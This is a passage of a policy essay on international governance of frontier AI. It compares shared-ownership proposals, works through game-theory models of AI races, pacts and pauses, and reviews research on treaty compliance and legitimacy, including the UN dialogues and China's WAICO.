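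The plan limits a training run to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. That is about twice the rough estimate for Grok 4, but more than 160 times what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, a model of similar ability. A country could therefore stay well below the limit while its companies copied most of the leader's abilities. The conditions for good standing also don't mention distillation. The project could lower the limit as training became more efficient, but a much lower limit would catch many more developers and be harder to enforce. At its current level, the limit would do more to restrain countries that wanted to overtake the leader than those that were content to follow it.

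Belfield's proposal relies on controlling chip sales rather than on a ban. Manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips first to the joint project, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. When the project moved on to newer chips, it could pass the old ones to licensed organisations in participating countries. This would give allies a strong reason to join and make it hard for outsiders to build anything comparable.

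Bostrom mostly attaches conditions to control of the company, not to its profits. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but shares with more votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. Washington could also offer the most powerful shares to countries that helped it restrict chip sales. A government that refused these conditions would lose influence but keep its dividends, so it would have less to lose by building its own frontier AI than under Forethought's plan.

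Every condition also makes the offer less attractive. Dennis and colleagues warn that a ban on competing models, or a duty to use the supplier's cloud services, could prevent recipients from developing independent technology. If the leader later withdrew the benefits, a country that had planned around them could be more vulnerable than if it had never accepted the offer. A sensible government would want a larger share or a better guarantee in return for such a condition.

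### The two fullest designs

Forethought and Bostrom have proposed the most detailed terms. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote Forethought's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", which is named after an international satellite organisation. He says that many of the details are probably wrong and that he doesn't currently plan to develop the plan further. Bostrom likewise gives some of his numbers only as illustrations.

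| | Forethought | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops AGI | One or more companies under contract to an intergovernmental organisation | One or more private companies, American in the main example |
| Who can own part of it | Governments first, then companies and individuals | Governments, companies and individuals, including those in rival states |
| How ownership is divided | United States 52%, other founders 15%, countries in good standing 10%, for sale in stages 23% | By the market, with perhaps a 20% limit for each country |
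| Votes | In proportion to ownership, but only for countries | One, ten or 1,000 per share, depending on the type of share |
| Restrictions on rival projects | Members and countries in good standing need permission for large training runs | None in the basic model, though governments can add them |
| Countries that refuse the terms | No AI-related trade with members | They can still own ordinary shares |

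Forethought's plan offers a rival very little money for staying out of the race. It reserves 10% of the project for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9% of the project, and a country with a tiny population about 0.03%. For the offer to keep China out of the race, China would have to value the access, the trade and the promises about its sovereignty much more than its dividend, or else join and buy a larger stake.

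Bostrom would let China buy a far larger share of the profits, but perhaps with very little control. If a company had 100 shares, one carrying 1,000 votes and the other 99 carrying one vote each, an investor with 20 of the ordinary shares would receive a fifth of the profits but cast less than 2% of the votes. That might satisfy a pension fund, but it would do little to reassure a government worried about how the company might use its system in a war.

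The host country would also benefit from Bostrom's model because it would collect most of the tax on the company's profits. He concedes that other countries might prefer an intergovernmental project whose profits the United States didn't tax. But a company could start much sooner than a project that needed a treaty, and private investors could provide most of the money.

### A worked example

The earlier example of a government deciding whether to pay for its own system assumed that the system would work and that the share was secure, but neither is certain in practice. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the decision depends on both risks.

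Suppose a state values its own frontier system at 100. Building one costs 25 and has a 40% chance of success, so the attempt is worth 0.4 × 100 − 25 = 15 on average. Access to the leader's system is worth 30 if it is certain to last, but 0.8 × 30 = 24 if it has only an 80% chance of lasting.

If the state has to choose, it joins when the access is more than 50% reliable, because 30 times the reliability is then more than 15. Joining can be the better choice even if the leader's system is worse than the one the state hopes to build, because the state might spend 25 and end up with nothing.

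Another state might be allowed to keep its access while building its own system, which it wants only as insurance. A working system would be worth 100 to the state if the access failed and nothing extra if the access lasted. If the access is 60% reliable, there is a 40% chance that the state will need its own system. An attempt to build one has a 40% chance of success, so its expected value is 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16. This is less than the cost of 25, so the state doesn't build. It builds only if the access is less than 37.5% reliable.

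This result depends on the state having no other use for its own system. If the system would still be worth 100 while the access lasted, it would add 70 to the 30 the state already had. A 40% chance of gaining 70 is worth 28, so the state would accept the leader's offer and still spend the 25 to build, even if the access were perfectly reliable. Only a condition against building, or some extra cost, would stop it from building.

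Fear can also change the decision. Suppose the state in the earlier example expects harm worth 50 if it lacks its own system, even if it has access to the leader's. Joining with perfect access is now worth 30 − 50 = −20. Building is worth 40 − 30 − 25 = −15, since the state has a 40% chance of gaining 100 and a 60% chance of suffering the harm, and spends 25 either way. The state therefore builds, even though it could have had perfect access by joining. If the leader's promises halved the harm to members, joining would be worth 30 − 25 = 5, and the state would join.

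Participation can also backfire by teaching the state how to build its own system. Without the added fear, perfect access was worth 30 and building was worth 15. If the state's engineers learned enough from the project to raise the state's chance of building successfully from 40% to 60%, building would be worth 35. The state would then have reason to leave the project even if its access had always been reliable.

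### A rival that wants independence

A rival that badly wants to be independent of the leader might value its own system at 200. With the same costs and chance of success, building is worth 0.4 × 200 − 25 = 55. Perfect access is still worth only 30, so the rival builds however reliable the access is. To change that, the leader would have to offer nearly twice as much or make the rival's project less likely to succeed. If export controls cut the chance of success to 25%, building would be worth 25, and the rival would join if it thought the access was more than 83% reliable. But a rival that had just lost its chip supply to those controls might find it hard to trust the leader that much.

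Bostrom accepts that the participation he proposes wouldn't overcome this desire for independence and is at present "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AGI efforts". Rivals might keep building even if they had invested heavily in the American company and trusted Washington to respect their property, because Washington could still refuse, on security grounds, to sell them its most advanced AI. But he can imagine even a great power slowing down and relying on the shared project if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was likely to end in catastrophe.

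Short of that, Bostrom hopes only that a stake might reduce the "urgency or scale" of a rival's efforts. The example leaves this out because the state in it can only build or not build. A real government could spend less or start later, and even a few months' delay could help a leader that wanted more time for safety tests. Bostrom also argues that rivals would have a stronger reason to build if the United States developed AGI alone. In his view, open investment could therefore be worthwhile even if it only made China's programme smaller or slower.

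## When can an offer from the leader keep a laggard out of the race?

The example of a state choosing whether to build or join assumed that the leader would make an offer and keep it. But a leader might think the laggard too weak to be worth an offer, or might withdraw the offer once the laggard has fallen further behind. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, can show when both sides would keep to an unenforceable deal. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in game-theory models of this problem, so the models' numbers illustrate an argument and don't predict what any government will do.

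### A pact to share older discoveries

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the other state, the laggard, stops doing research. The working paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency because Stafford and Trager see a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The full draft is marked preliminary, and no later version seems to have appeared.

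In the model, each state has a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. Each period, both states decide whether to pay for research. Research has a fixed chance of discovering one more unit for the state that funds it, so a lucky laggard can overtake the leader. Research also has a fixed chance of causing an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery at the frontier might turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the balance between the two states, but nobody knows in advance which one will be. The race ends when one state makes that discovery, and in every later period that state receives a prize and the other suffers a loss.

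Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, transformative AI, to itself. If either side cheats, both go back to racing and never cooperate again.

Both states can gain if the leader shares its knowledge and the laggard stays out of the race. The leader no longer risks losing, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for it. Fewer accidents happen because only the leader experiments, and it tests what it shares before handing it over.

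### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In Stafford and Trager's numerical example, a period of research costs 1 and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI, so a leader working alone would need 25 periods on average to develop it. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 a period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Each state's research causes accidents that lower both states' payoffs by 0.25 a period on average. After the race, the winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. Both states value each period 5% less than the one before, so an extra 0.45 in every future period is worth about 8.6 today.

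A laggard too far behind to win will still keep doing research, because each period it costs 1.25, including damage from the laggard's own accidents, and brings a 40% chance of a unit worth 8.6, or about 3.4 on average. Under the pact, the laggard would receive slightly fewer units, worth about 3.1 a period, but at no cost, so it prefers the pact. A laggard only one unit behind has a good chance of winning, so it prefers to race.

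The leader is tempted to withhold a unit because doing so keeps an advantage worth about 8.6, however large the gap is. But the laggard then starts research again, which means more accidents and some risk that the leader loses the race. That risk shrinks as the gap grows, so a leader that is far enough ahead stops sharing. The table shows the result at each gap, and how it changes if the loser of the race loses only 1 per period.

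| Gap in units | Losing the race costs 4 a period | Losing the race costs 1 a period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The laggard breaks the pact | The leader breaks the pact |
| 2 | Both keep the pact | The leader breaks the pact |
| 3 or more | The leader breaks the pact | The leader breaks the pact |

The pact is easier to keep when the stakes are higher. If losing the race would do little harm, the laggard would accept the pact however far behind it was, but the leader wouldn't share anything because it would have little to fear from a race.

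Stafford and Trager call this need for a middling gap the Goldilocks effect. It appears only when ordinary AI knowledge is moderately valuable. If a unit were worth 0.3 a period instead of 0.9, research would bring a distant laggard about 1.1 a period at a cost of 1.25, so the laggard would give up without any offer, which they call the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary knowledge is valuable enough, an offer fails whatever the gap, because both sides gain too much by cheating.

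Nobody knows whether today's gap, perhaps six to nine months, corresponds to one, two or three in the model. The model still complicates the case for combining participation with export controls. Controls that widen the gap make a laggard more willing to accept an offer, but they can also make the leader less willing to honor it.

### Why cash can fail where sharing works

A leader might prefer to pay the laggard rather than share any of its own discoveries. If it pays the full amount at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments avoid that problem but create another.

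Suppose the laggard would give up on its own if the gap reached five units. If the leader pays cash and shares nothing, its discoveries widen the gap. At a gap of five, the leader can stop paying without starting a race. The laggard expects this, so it races at four, its last good chance. The leader expects that, so it has no reason to keep paying at three. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first payment, so the two never make the deal.

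Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap doesn't grow. The laggard could return to the race at any time with as good a chance as it had at the start, so the leader always has a reason to keep its promise. According to the public abstract of *The IAEA Solution*, this is why sharing can work even when the leader can't credibly promise to pay.

When discoveries are rare enough, cash payments last so long that the laggard stays out of the race rather than risk losing them, and in some versions of the model only cash works. A laggard that takes cash also falls further behind, which makes it less likely to rejoin the race after some unexpected event. Sharing does better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off.

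Most of the offers leaders find easiest to make resemble cash. These include dividends and paid access, which lets a country use the technology without learning how to make it. Joint development is closer to sharing the technology because it teaches the partner's engineers. As with the allies in Belfield's proposal, the laggard's share is most secure while it could still build a rival system, so the pact reduces its desire to compete only by preserving its ability to do so.

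### How much each side minds losing

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies how much risk competitors take when none of them can leave the race. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so a less skilled team can win by choosing a lower safety level.

The risk depends heavily on enmity, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

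Suppose a safe victory is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the enmity. Both teams know that the leader is skilled enough to win with a safety level up to 0.2 above its rival's. If enmity is 1, the second team considers the leader's safe victory as bad as a disaster, so it would cut its own safety to zero for a chance to win. The leader can then win with a safety level of at most 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

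If enmity is 0.4, the second team won't lower its safety level below 0.3. Winning at that level is worth 0.3 to it, the same as losing to a leader whose safety level is 0.5 (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The leader can therefore choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Giving the laggard a share in the leader's success works like reducing enmity, because it makes the leader's victory less bad for the laggard. So participation might make a race safer even if nobody dropped out. But a small share wouldn't achieve much, since reducing enmity from 1 to 0.8 lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75%.

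Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow when there are more teams, and when teams know more about each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Stafford and Trager think information looks harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model because the teams know exactly what they must do to win. They expect information to do more good when nobody knows how far away transformative AI is, because states need information to notice and punish cheating.

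*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models how enmity and the size of the gap between competitors together affect a race. In the model, a distant laggard tends to accept defeat, but a capable and hostile one cuts corners on safety because it can't win otherwise. If that laggard catches up, the shared danger can fall because it no longer has to cut corners to win. This implies that a close rival needs a reason to hold back more than a poor country or an ally does.

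There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps at a growing risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move, contrary to the researchers' prediction. An exploratory analysis found fairly strong evidence that people took more risks after their opponent had done so. The link between falling behind and taking risks was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Players couldn't drop out, so the experiment can't show whether someone with no hope of catching up would give up.

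### When both sides fear a disaster

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two selfish states might both stop developing superintelligence without any payment. In its model, each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If they fear it less, they may both race, or pause only if they trust each other. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

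A simplified version of that laggard's choice shows what participation could add. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it pauses, a safe victory is worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. Winning by racing is worth 0.85 minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe. The laggard therefore pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the leader guarantees the loser 0.3, that threshold falls to about 3.7. The offer makes a pause more likely, but the laggard still has to fear catastrophe a great deal.

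Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that this fear is growing. But these mostly show what scientists and the public think, and a government might weigh the risks differently.

Even if two states agree to pause, each may worry that the other will cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a pause could last despite that worry. In its main example, honest cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the open race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then about 2.5 (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1), no more than that of honest cooperation.

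But the other country has to discover the cheating in time to respond, and it has less time to do so the longer the pause lasts. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts a year into it needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement. Gan chose most of these values for illustration, so the exact dates mean little, but the time to respond would shrink in any pause during which computing power kept growing.

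Stafford and Trager's pact has this problem too. Even if the leader kept the knowledge gap constant, as promised, the laggard's growing stock of chips could make rejoining the race more and more attractive.

The two models also differ on how a large gap between leader and follower affects a deal. In Gan's model, a follower that needs longer to catch up is easier to make an agreement with, because the leader has more time to respond to cheating. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is too far ahead may lose interest in a deal. The models differ mainly because Gan's leader holds back for fear of a catastrophe, whereas Stafford and Trager's leader shares mainly for fear of being overtaken. Limits on chip sales could therefore support a mutual pause but undermine a pact to share knowledge if they widen the gap.

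### Restraint without keeping the laggard out

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms risk a shared disaster whenever the better of their two systems gets ahead of safety research. They race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, they may do either.

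The strategy that keeps the firms safe has the leader wait until either safety research or the laggard catches up, while the laggard develops as fast as it can. Once the laggard has copied the leader's achievement, the two slow down together. A leader that mainly wants to avoid disaster might therefore do better to let the laggard catch up than to pay it to stay behind, though the leader would give up its advantage.

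This kind of restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for longer, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Restraint also depends on trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't restart development once they stop, and that learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If each firm thinks the other is likely to be a reckless type that never stops, both race until disaster strikes. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

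### How well the assumptions fit AI

Treating the race as having two players is a tolerable simplification at the frontier, where the United States and China have most of the computing power. Its main weakness is that it leaves out third countries. A laggard that gave up research would have to worry about them overtaking it, and the leader might have to make each of them an offer too.

The assumption that states can see each other's research is less likely to hold, but a pact can survive some secrecy. Stafford and Trager tested a version in which the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard is still better off not cheating if transformative AI is far off or accidents would do a lot of damage, because an accident would expose the secret programme. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one unit on a fixed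 schedule. That version could suit AI, because companies often keep their best models to themselves. The largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide, but a laggard could do smaller experiments and distillation without attracting much attention.

A bigger problem is that states don't make most of the decisions. Stafford and Trager allow for private research as long as each government can control who gets the results. To carry out the pact, Washington would have to make American companies hand over discoveries that earn them money, and Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from doing research they think they need to survive.

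*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how strong companies' own incentives to race could be. In the main example, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. Each laboratory races partly because speed improves its chance of winning the market, and partly because its rivals bear most of the extra danger it creates.

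If speed had no effect on who won the market, the laboratories would slow down on their own and the risk would fall to 12%. An agreement to split the winnings equally would have the same effect in the model, which suggests that profit-sharing between competing companies could reduce the risk far more than a dividend paid to their governments. But every laboratory would have to join, because the risk would fall only to 57% if just one slowed to the pace of the common rule. The result also depends on the starting risk of 75%, which Gan took from a scenario by other forecasters. With a starting risk of 25%, ending the contest for the market closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the main example.

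The biggest problem for the pact is its assumption that the leader controls what the laggard learns. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can get the leader's older knowledge only by rediscovering it or being given it by the leader. In AI, laggards already get much of it from published papers, open-weight models and distillation. In Gan's two-country model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas without any pact, though Gan inferred that figure from assumptions about how fast the follower catches up. Withholding older knowledge would therefore be little punishment for cheating, and the leader would have to offer something better protected, such as chips or nearly current model weights.

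That makes it harder to separate safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge. A nuclear supplier can try to help with power stations and not with bombs, but an AI model that is good at finding software flaws can be used to repair them or to exploit them. Stafford and Trager's model includes accidents, but not the possibility that a laggard uses the leader's gifts against the leader. It also treats ordinary discoveries and transformative AI as steps in the same sequence, so every gift moves the laggard closer to transformative AI. The laggard stays the same distance behind only if the leader keeps progressing. A leader that paused for safety reasons would make no new discoveries to trigger further gifts.

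The pact also depends on transformative AI being a long way off. It guarantees that the leader will win, so the laggard has to accept the loss that follows. In the numerical example, the knowledge the laggard can expect to receive before the race ends is worth about 35 to it today, roughly the same as the loss it can expect afterwards. If half of all discoveries led to transformative AI, the leader would win after five periods on average, and the knowledge would be worth only about 7, compared with a loss of about 63. A laggard that expected the race to end this soon would give up very little by racing, even if its chance of winning was small.

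A promise from the leader to treat the laggard well if it loses could make a deal possible over a wider range of gaps between the two, because it would reduce the laggard's fear of losing without reducing the leader's. But the leader would have to keep the promise after it had won, when the laggard could no longer threaten to rejoin the race.

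## Does legitimacy change behaviour, apart from the benefits it brings?

In the game-theory models, a state keeps a bargain only while it expects to gain from it, so a laggard can't rely on the leader's promises once the leader has won. Both sides might keep the bargain more reliably if they believed it was legitimate. Other governments that thought the leading project had a right to set rules for them might refrain from copying it even when they would gain by copying, and the leader might keep its promises after it no longer had to.

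Political scientists call this belief legitimacy. It is easy to confuse with the benefits that usually come with it. If a country gives up its model programme after receiving both a vote and a dividend, either could be the reason.

### Fear, advantage and belief

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguished three reasons why a state might obey a rule. It may fear punishment (coercion), gain by obeying (self-interest), or believe that it ought to obey (legitimacy).

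A coerced state obeys while somebody is watching, so coercion requires a lot of surveillance, and it also causes resentment. A self-interested state keeps weighing whether to comply and leaves when it finds a better option. A state that thinks a rule is legitimate mostly stops weighing this, because the rule has become part of how it understands its own interests. Legitimacy takes longer to establish than a threat but takes fewer resources to maintain. That would matter for AI, since in Gan's model of a pause the cost of monitoring eventually exceeds the value of the agreement.

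Legitimacy might have to be very strong to stop a determined rival. In the earlier example, a rival gained 55 by building its own system and 30 by joining the leader's. If believing that building was wrong simply reduced the gain from building, it would have to reduce it by more than 25 for the rival to prefer joining. That is nearly as much as the rival gains by joining. Hurd would probably object to this calculation, because in his account a legitimate rule changes what a state wants and doesn't just add to the penalty for disobeying.

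He is also describing only what states believe. An arrangement can be legitimate in his sense and still be unjust.

### Why states might obey rules they think fair

The lawyer Thomas Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, argues that states feel drawn to comply with a rule when they think its makers followed the right process. The pull is stronger if the rule is clear, carries recognised signs of authority, fits with other rules, and was made under the community's accepted procedures.

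Franck illustrates clarity with two treaties on the seabed. A 1958 treaty let coastal states claim the seabed as far out as anyone could exploit its resources, so the limit moved whenever drilling improved. A 1982 treaty set limits in nautical miles, which would be much harder for a state to stretch. By this standard, a limit on the number of operations in a training run should work better than a ban on "dangerous" models.

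The right process traditionally includes consent, because states are formally equal and only their agreement can restrict them. Forethought's plan does poorly on consent, because nine founders would write the rules and other countries could refuse them only by giving up AI-related trade with members. Many governments would see that as a threat, whatever dividend they received.

Franck's idea of fairness also includes a just division of benefits, so what a state is paid can affect whether it thinks the project is fair. China might resent a 0.9% share of the world's most important project as both an insult and a bad deal. Raising the share might then change China's view of the project as well as its earnings.

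Franck cites Tom Tyler's study of why Americans obey the law as evidence that legitimacy affects behaviour. Tyler found that people who think an authority has the right to tell them what to do will obey it whether or not they risk punishment. But Tyler studied individuals, so his finding is weak evidence about how governments behave, since their officials change and often disagree with one another.

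In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) study governments and think states generally keep their treaties, partly because weighing the pros and cons afresh each time takes a lot of effort and officials are used to following rules. Long negotiations can also change what a government wants. Some of this is closer to habit, which Thomas (2013) treats as separate from legitimacy.

"On Compliance" (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) attributes most treaty breaches to unclear wording, a lack of means, or the time it takes to change an economy, and considers deliberate defiance rare. A treaty on sulphur pollution, for example, binds governments, but the pollution comes from power stations and cars. A treaty against distillation would have the same problem, because Beijing would have to police Alibaba, Moonshot and many smaller companies. If those companies broke the rules, other states would find it hard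 to tell whether Beijing was unable or unwilling to stop them.

Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can verify how often states comply with treaties. For example, it isn't obvious how to score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan. They also point out that a treaty can fail even when states obey it. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Forethought's limit on training runs could fail in the same way, because it wouldn't stop distillation.

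### Promises that cost nothing

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but think it proves very little, because states choose their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They offer the analogy of a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, hears few mistakes at its concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestra now plays easier music.

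The householder in the earlier example gave her spare keys only to neighbours she trusted. With treaties, the terms matter as well as the choice of members, because even an untrustworthy state will keep a promise to do what it would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done.

States are more tempted to cheat on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger enforcement. In one numerical example, two countries each start with a 100% tariff. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% survives if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Even if retaliation lasts forever, the deepest cut they can sustain is about 37%.

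Several famous agreements required little change from their members. The 1972 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze long-range missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers, and its successor left room for nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. The naval treaty that followed the First World War required much more, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced, and the United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

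A pledge not to build frontier AI would require almost no change in behaviour from most countries, because they couldn't build it anyway. Suppose 100 countries sign, only three of them could build a frontier system, and one of those three does. The compliance rate is 99%, even though the pledge failed to restrain a third of the countries it was meant to restrain.

Downs and colleagues concede that a few deep agreements had little enforcement, including the START treaty, which cut strategic warheads by about 40%. But they suspect the treaty was shallower than it looks, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its arsenal anyway.

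The ozone case is also ambiguous, because the negotiations may have caused some of the cuts that countries made before ratifying the Montreal Protocol. Governments held their first conference on the ozone layer in 1977, a decade before the Protocol, and Chayes and Chayes' argument suggests that the long negotiations could have persuaded countries to cut early. Measuring depth against what states would have done "anyway" would miss any such effect.

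Other evidence fits both views. Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two centuries of American foreign policy and found only forty interesting cases in which keeping a commitment was seriously inconvenient. That could mean states take their promises seriously, or that they seldom promise anything inconvenient. Statistical methods can partly correct for this selectiveness in what states promise, but the political scientist Beth Simmons calls them highly imperfect.

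The objection weakens the evidence that legitimacy changes behaviour, but it doesn't show that self-interest explains everything. Hurd makes the fair point that explanations based on self-interest need evidence too, and that being able to invent a selfish motive for any action doesn't prove it was the real one.

### How to tell belief from interest

Since all three motives can produce the same behaviour, Hurd also looks at what governments say and do alongside it. Leaders' explanations are unreliable, because some want to look principled and others want to look tough. Excuses may reveal a little more, since a government that insists it hasn't broken a rule at least thinks the rule is worth appealing to. Hurd also considers whether other states defend an institution under attack, though they might do that out of self-interest. He prefers to work out what would happen under each motive and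 compare that with what states do.

For a state that has agreed not to build a rival AI system, the motives suggest different reactions to a change in circumstances.

| Motive | Inspections stop | Benefits stop | The leader rewrites the rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The state builds | Little change while the threat lasts | Little change while the threat lasts |
| Self-interest | It builds if it can keep the benefits | It builds if that now pays | Little change if its benefits are safe |
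| Legitimacy | Little change | Little change at first | It may build in protest |

The last column, which looks like the best test, doesn't fully separate legitimacy from self-interest, because a vote protects a country's future benefits and even a selfish government would worry about losing it. A cleaner test would change the process without changing anyone's power or income. For example, researchers could show officials identical agreements and tell half the officials that their own government had helped write the text. Any difference in support would come from the process, though approving of a text in a survey is much easier than cancelling a programme worth billions.

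### What excluded states do short of defiance

A government that dislikes an arrangement has many options short of breaking the rules or building a frontier system. It can make its own access deal with a supplier or take its complaint to a different institution.

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe two versions of the second strategy. Dissatisfied states may shift their efforts to an existing body with friendlier rules or found a competing one. Both require a realistic alternative, which usually means the support of a powerful state. The existing institution will often give way if the alternative is credible. If it doesn't believe the threat, or if a member blocks reform, a rival institution becomes more likely.

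China, for example, proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, after years of dissatisfaction with its share of the votes in lenders dominated by the United States, Europe and Japan. The bank opened in 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain and Germany, while the United States stayed out. Few other dissatisfied countries could have afforded to set up such a bank.

Founding a rival institution can eventually lead to more cooperation. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that because a new institution is costly, creating one shows that its founders are serious, which can persuade the older institution to reach an agreement with them. A national AI programme might work the same way if a government started it mainly to get a better offer.

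Whether a better offer would satisfy the founders depends on what they object to. *Varieties of contested multilateralism* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl, 2016) separates unhappiness with an institution's policies from unhappiness with its political order. Cheaper access to models could settle a complaint about policy, but it would do much less to satisfy a government that objects to Washington deciding who gets access.

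### Who has a say over AI

In 2024 the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* examined seven prominent non-UN initiatives to set international rules for AI and found that 118 countries had joined none of them, while seven had joined all of them. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists the seven as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, which are the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies.

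The count leaves out UN agreements, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so the 118 countries did take part in some discussions. Only nine of them were among the top 60 AI nations. The other 109 had little prospect of building a frontier system, so excluding them, though perhaps unfair, is unlikely to have created many rivals.

The UN has since tried to include everyone. Its scientific panel met for the first time in March 2026, and every government had an equal seat at the Global Dialogue in Geneva that July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such panels need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that they decline if they lose the balance between the two. New co-chairs were preparing a second Dialogue by November, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the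 Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The preparations for Geneva gave some idea of what governments want. Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. So when consulted, governments asked above all for help developing their own abilities, which a vote alone wouldn't give them.

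China has offered a different forum. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also attended and said that every nation needs a seat at the table.

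WAICO looks like a competitor to the clubs led by rich democracies, though it may not yet meet Morse and Keohane's definition, which requires its rules to conflict with or substantially change existing ones. Members' motives are also hard to separate. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Xi announced 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries the day after the signing. A government might have joined because it thought the organisation legitimate, wanted training, or wanted to please Beijing.

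### Has a voice ever stopped anyone building?

Joining WAICO or speaking in Geneva does not oblige a government to cancel a data centre. To show that having a say changed a decision to build, researchers would need to find a government that could afford a competitive model, planned to build one, and then dropped or delayed the plan after gaining influence over the leader's rules. The case would only count if the government received no extra money, chips or access at the same time.

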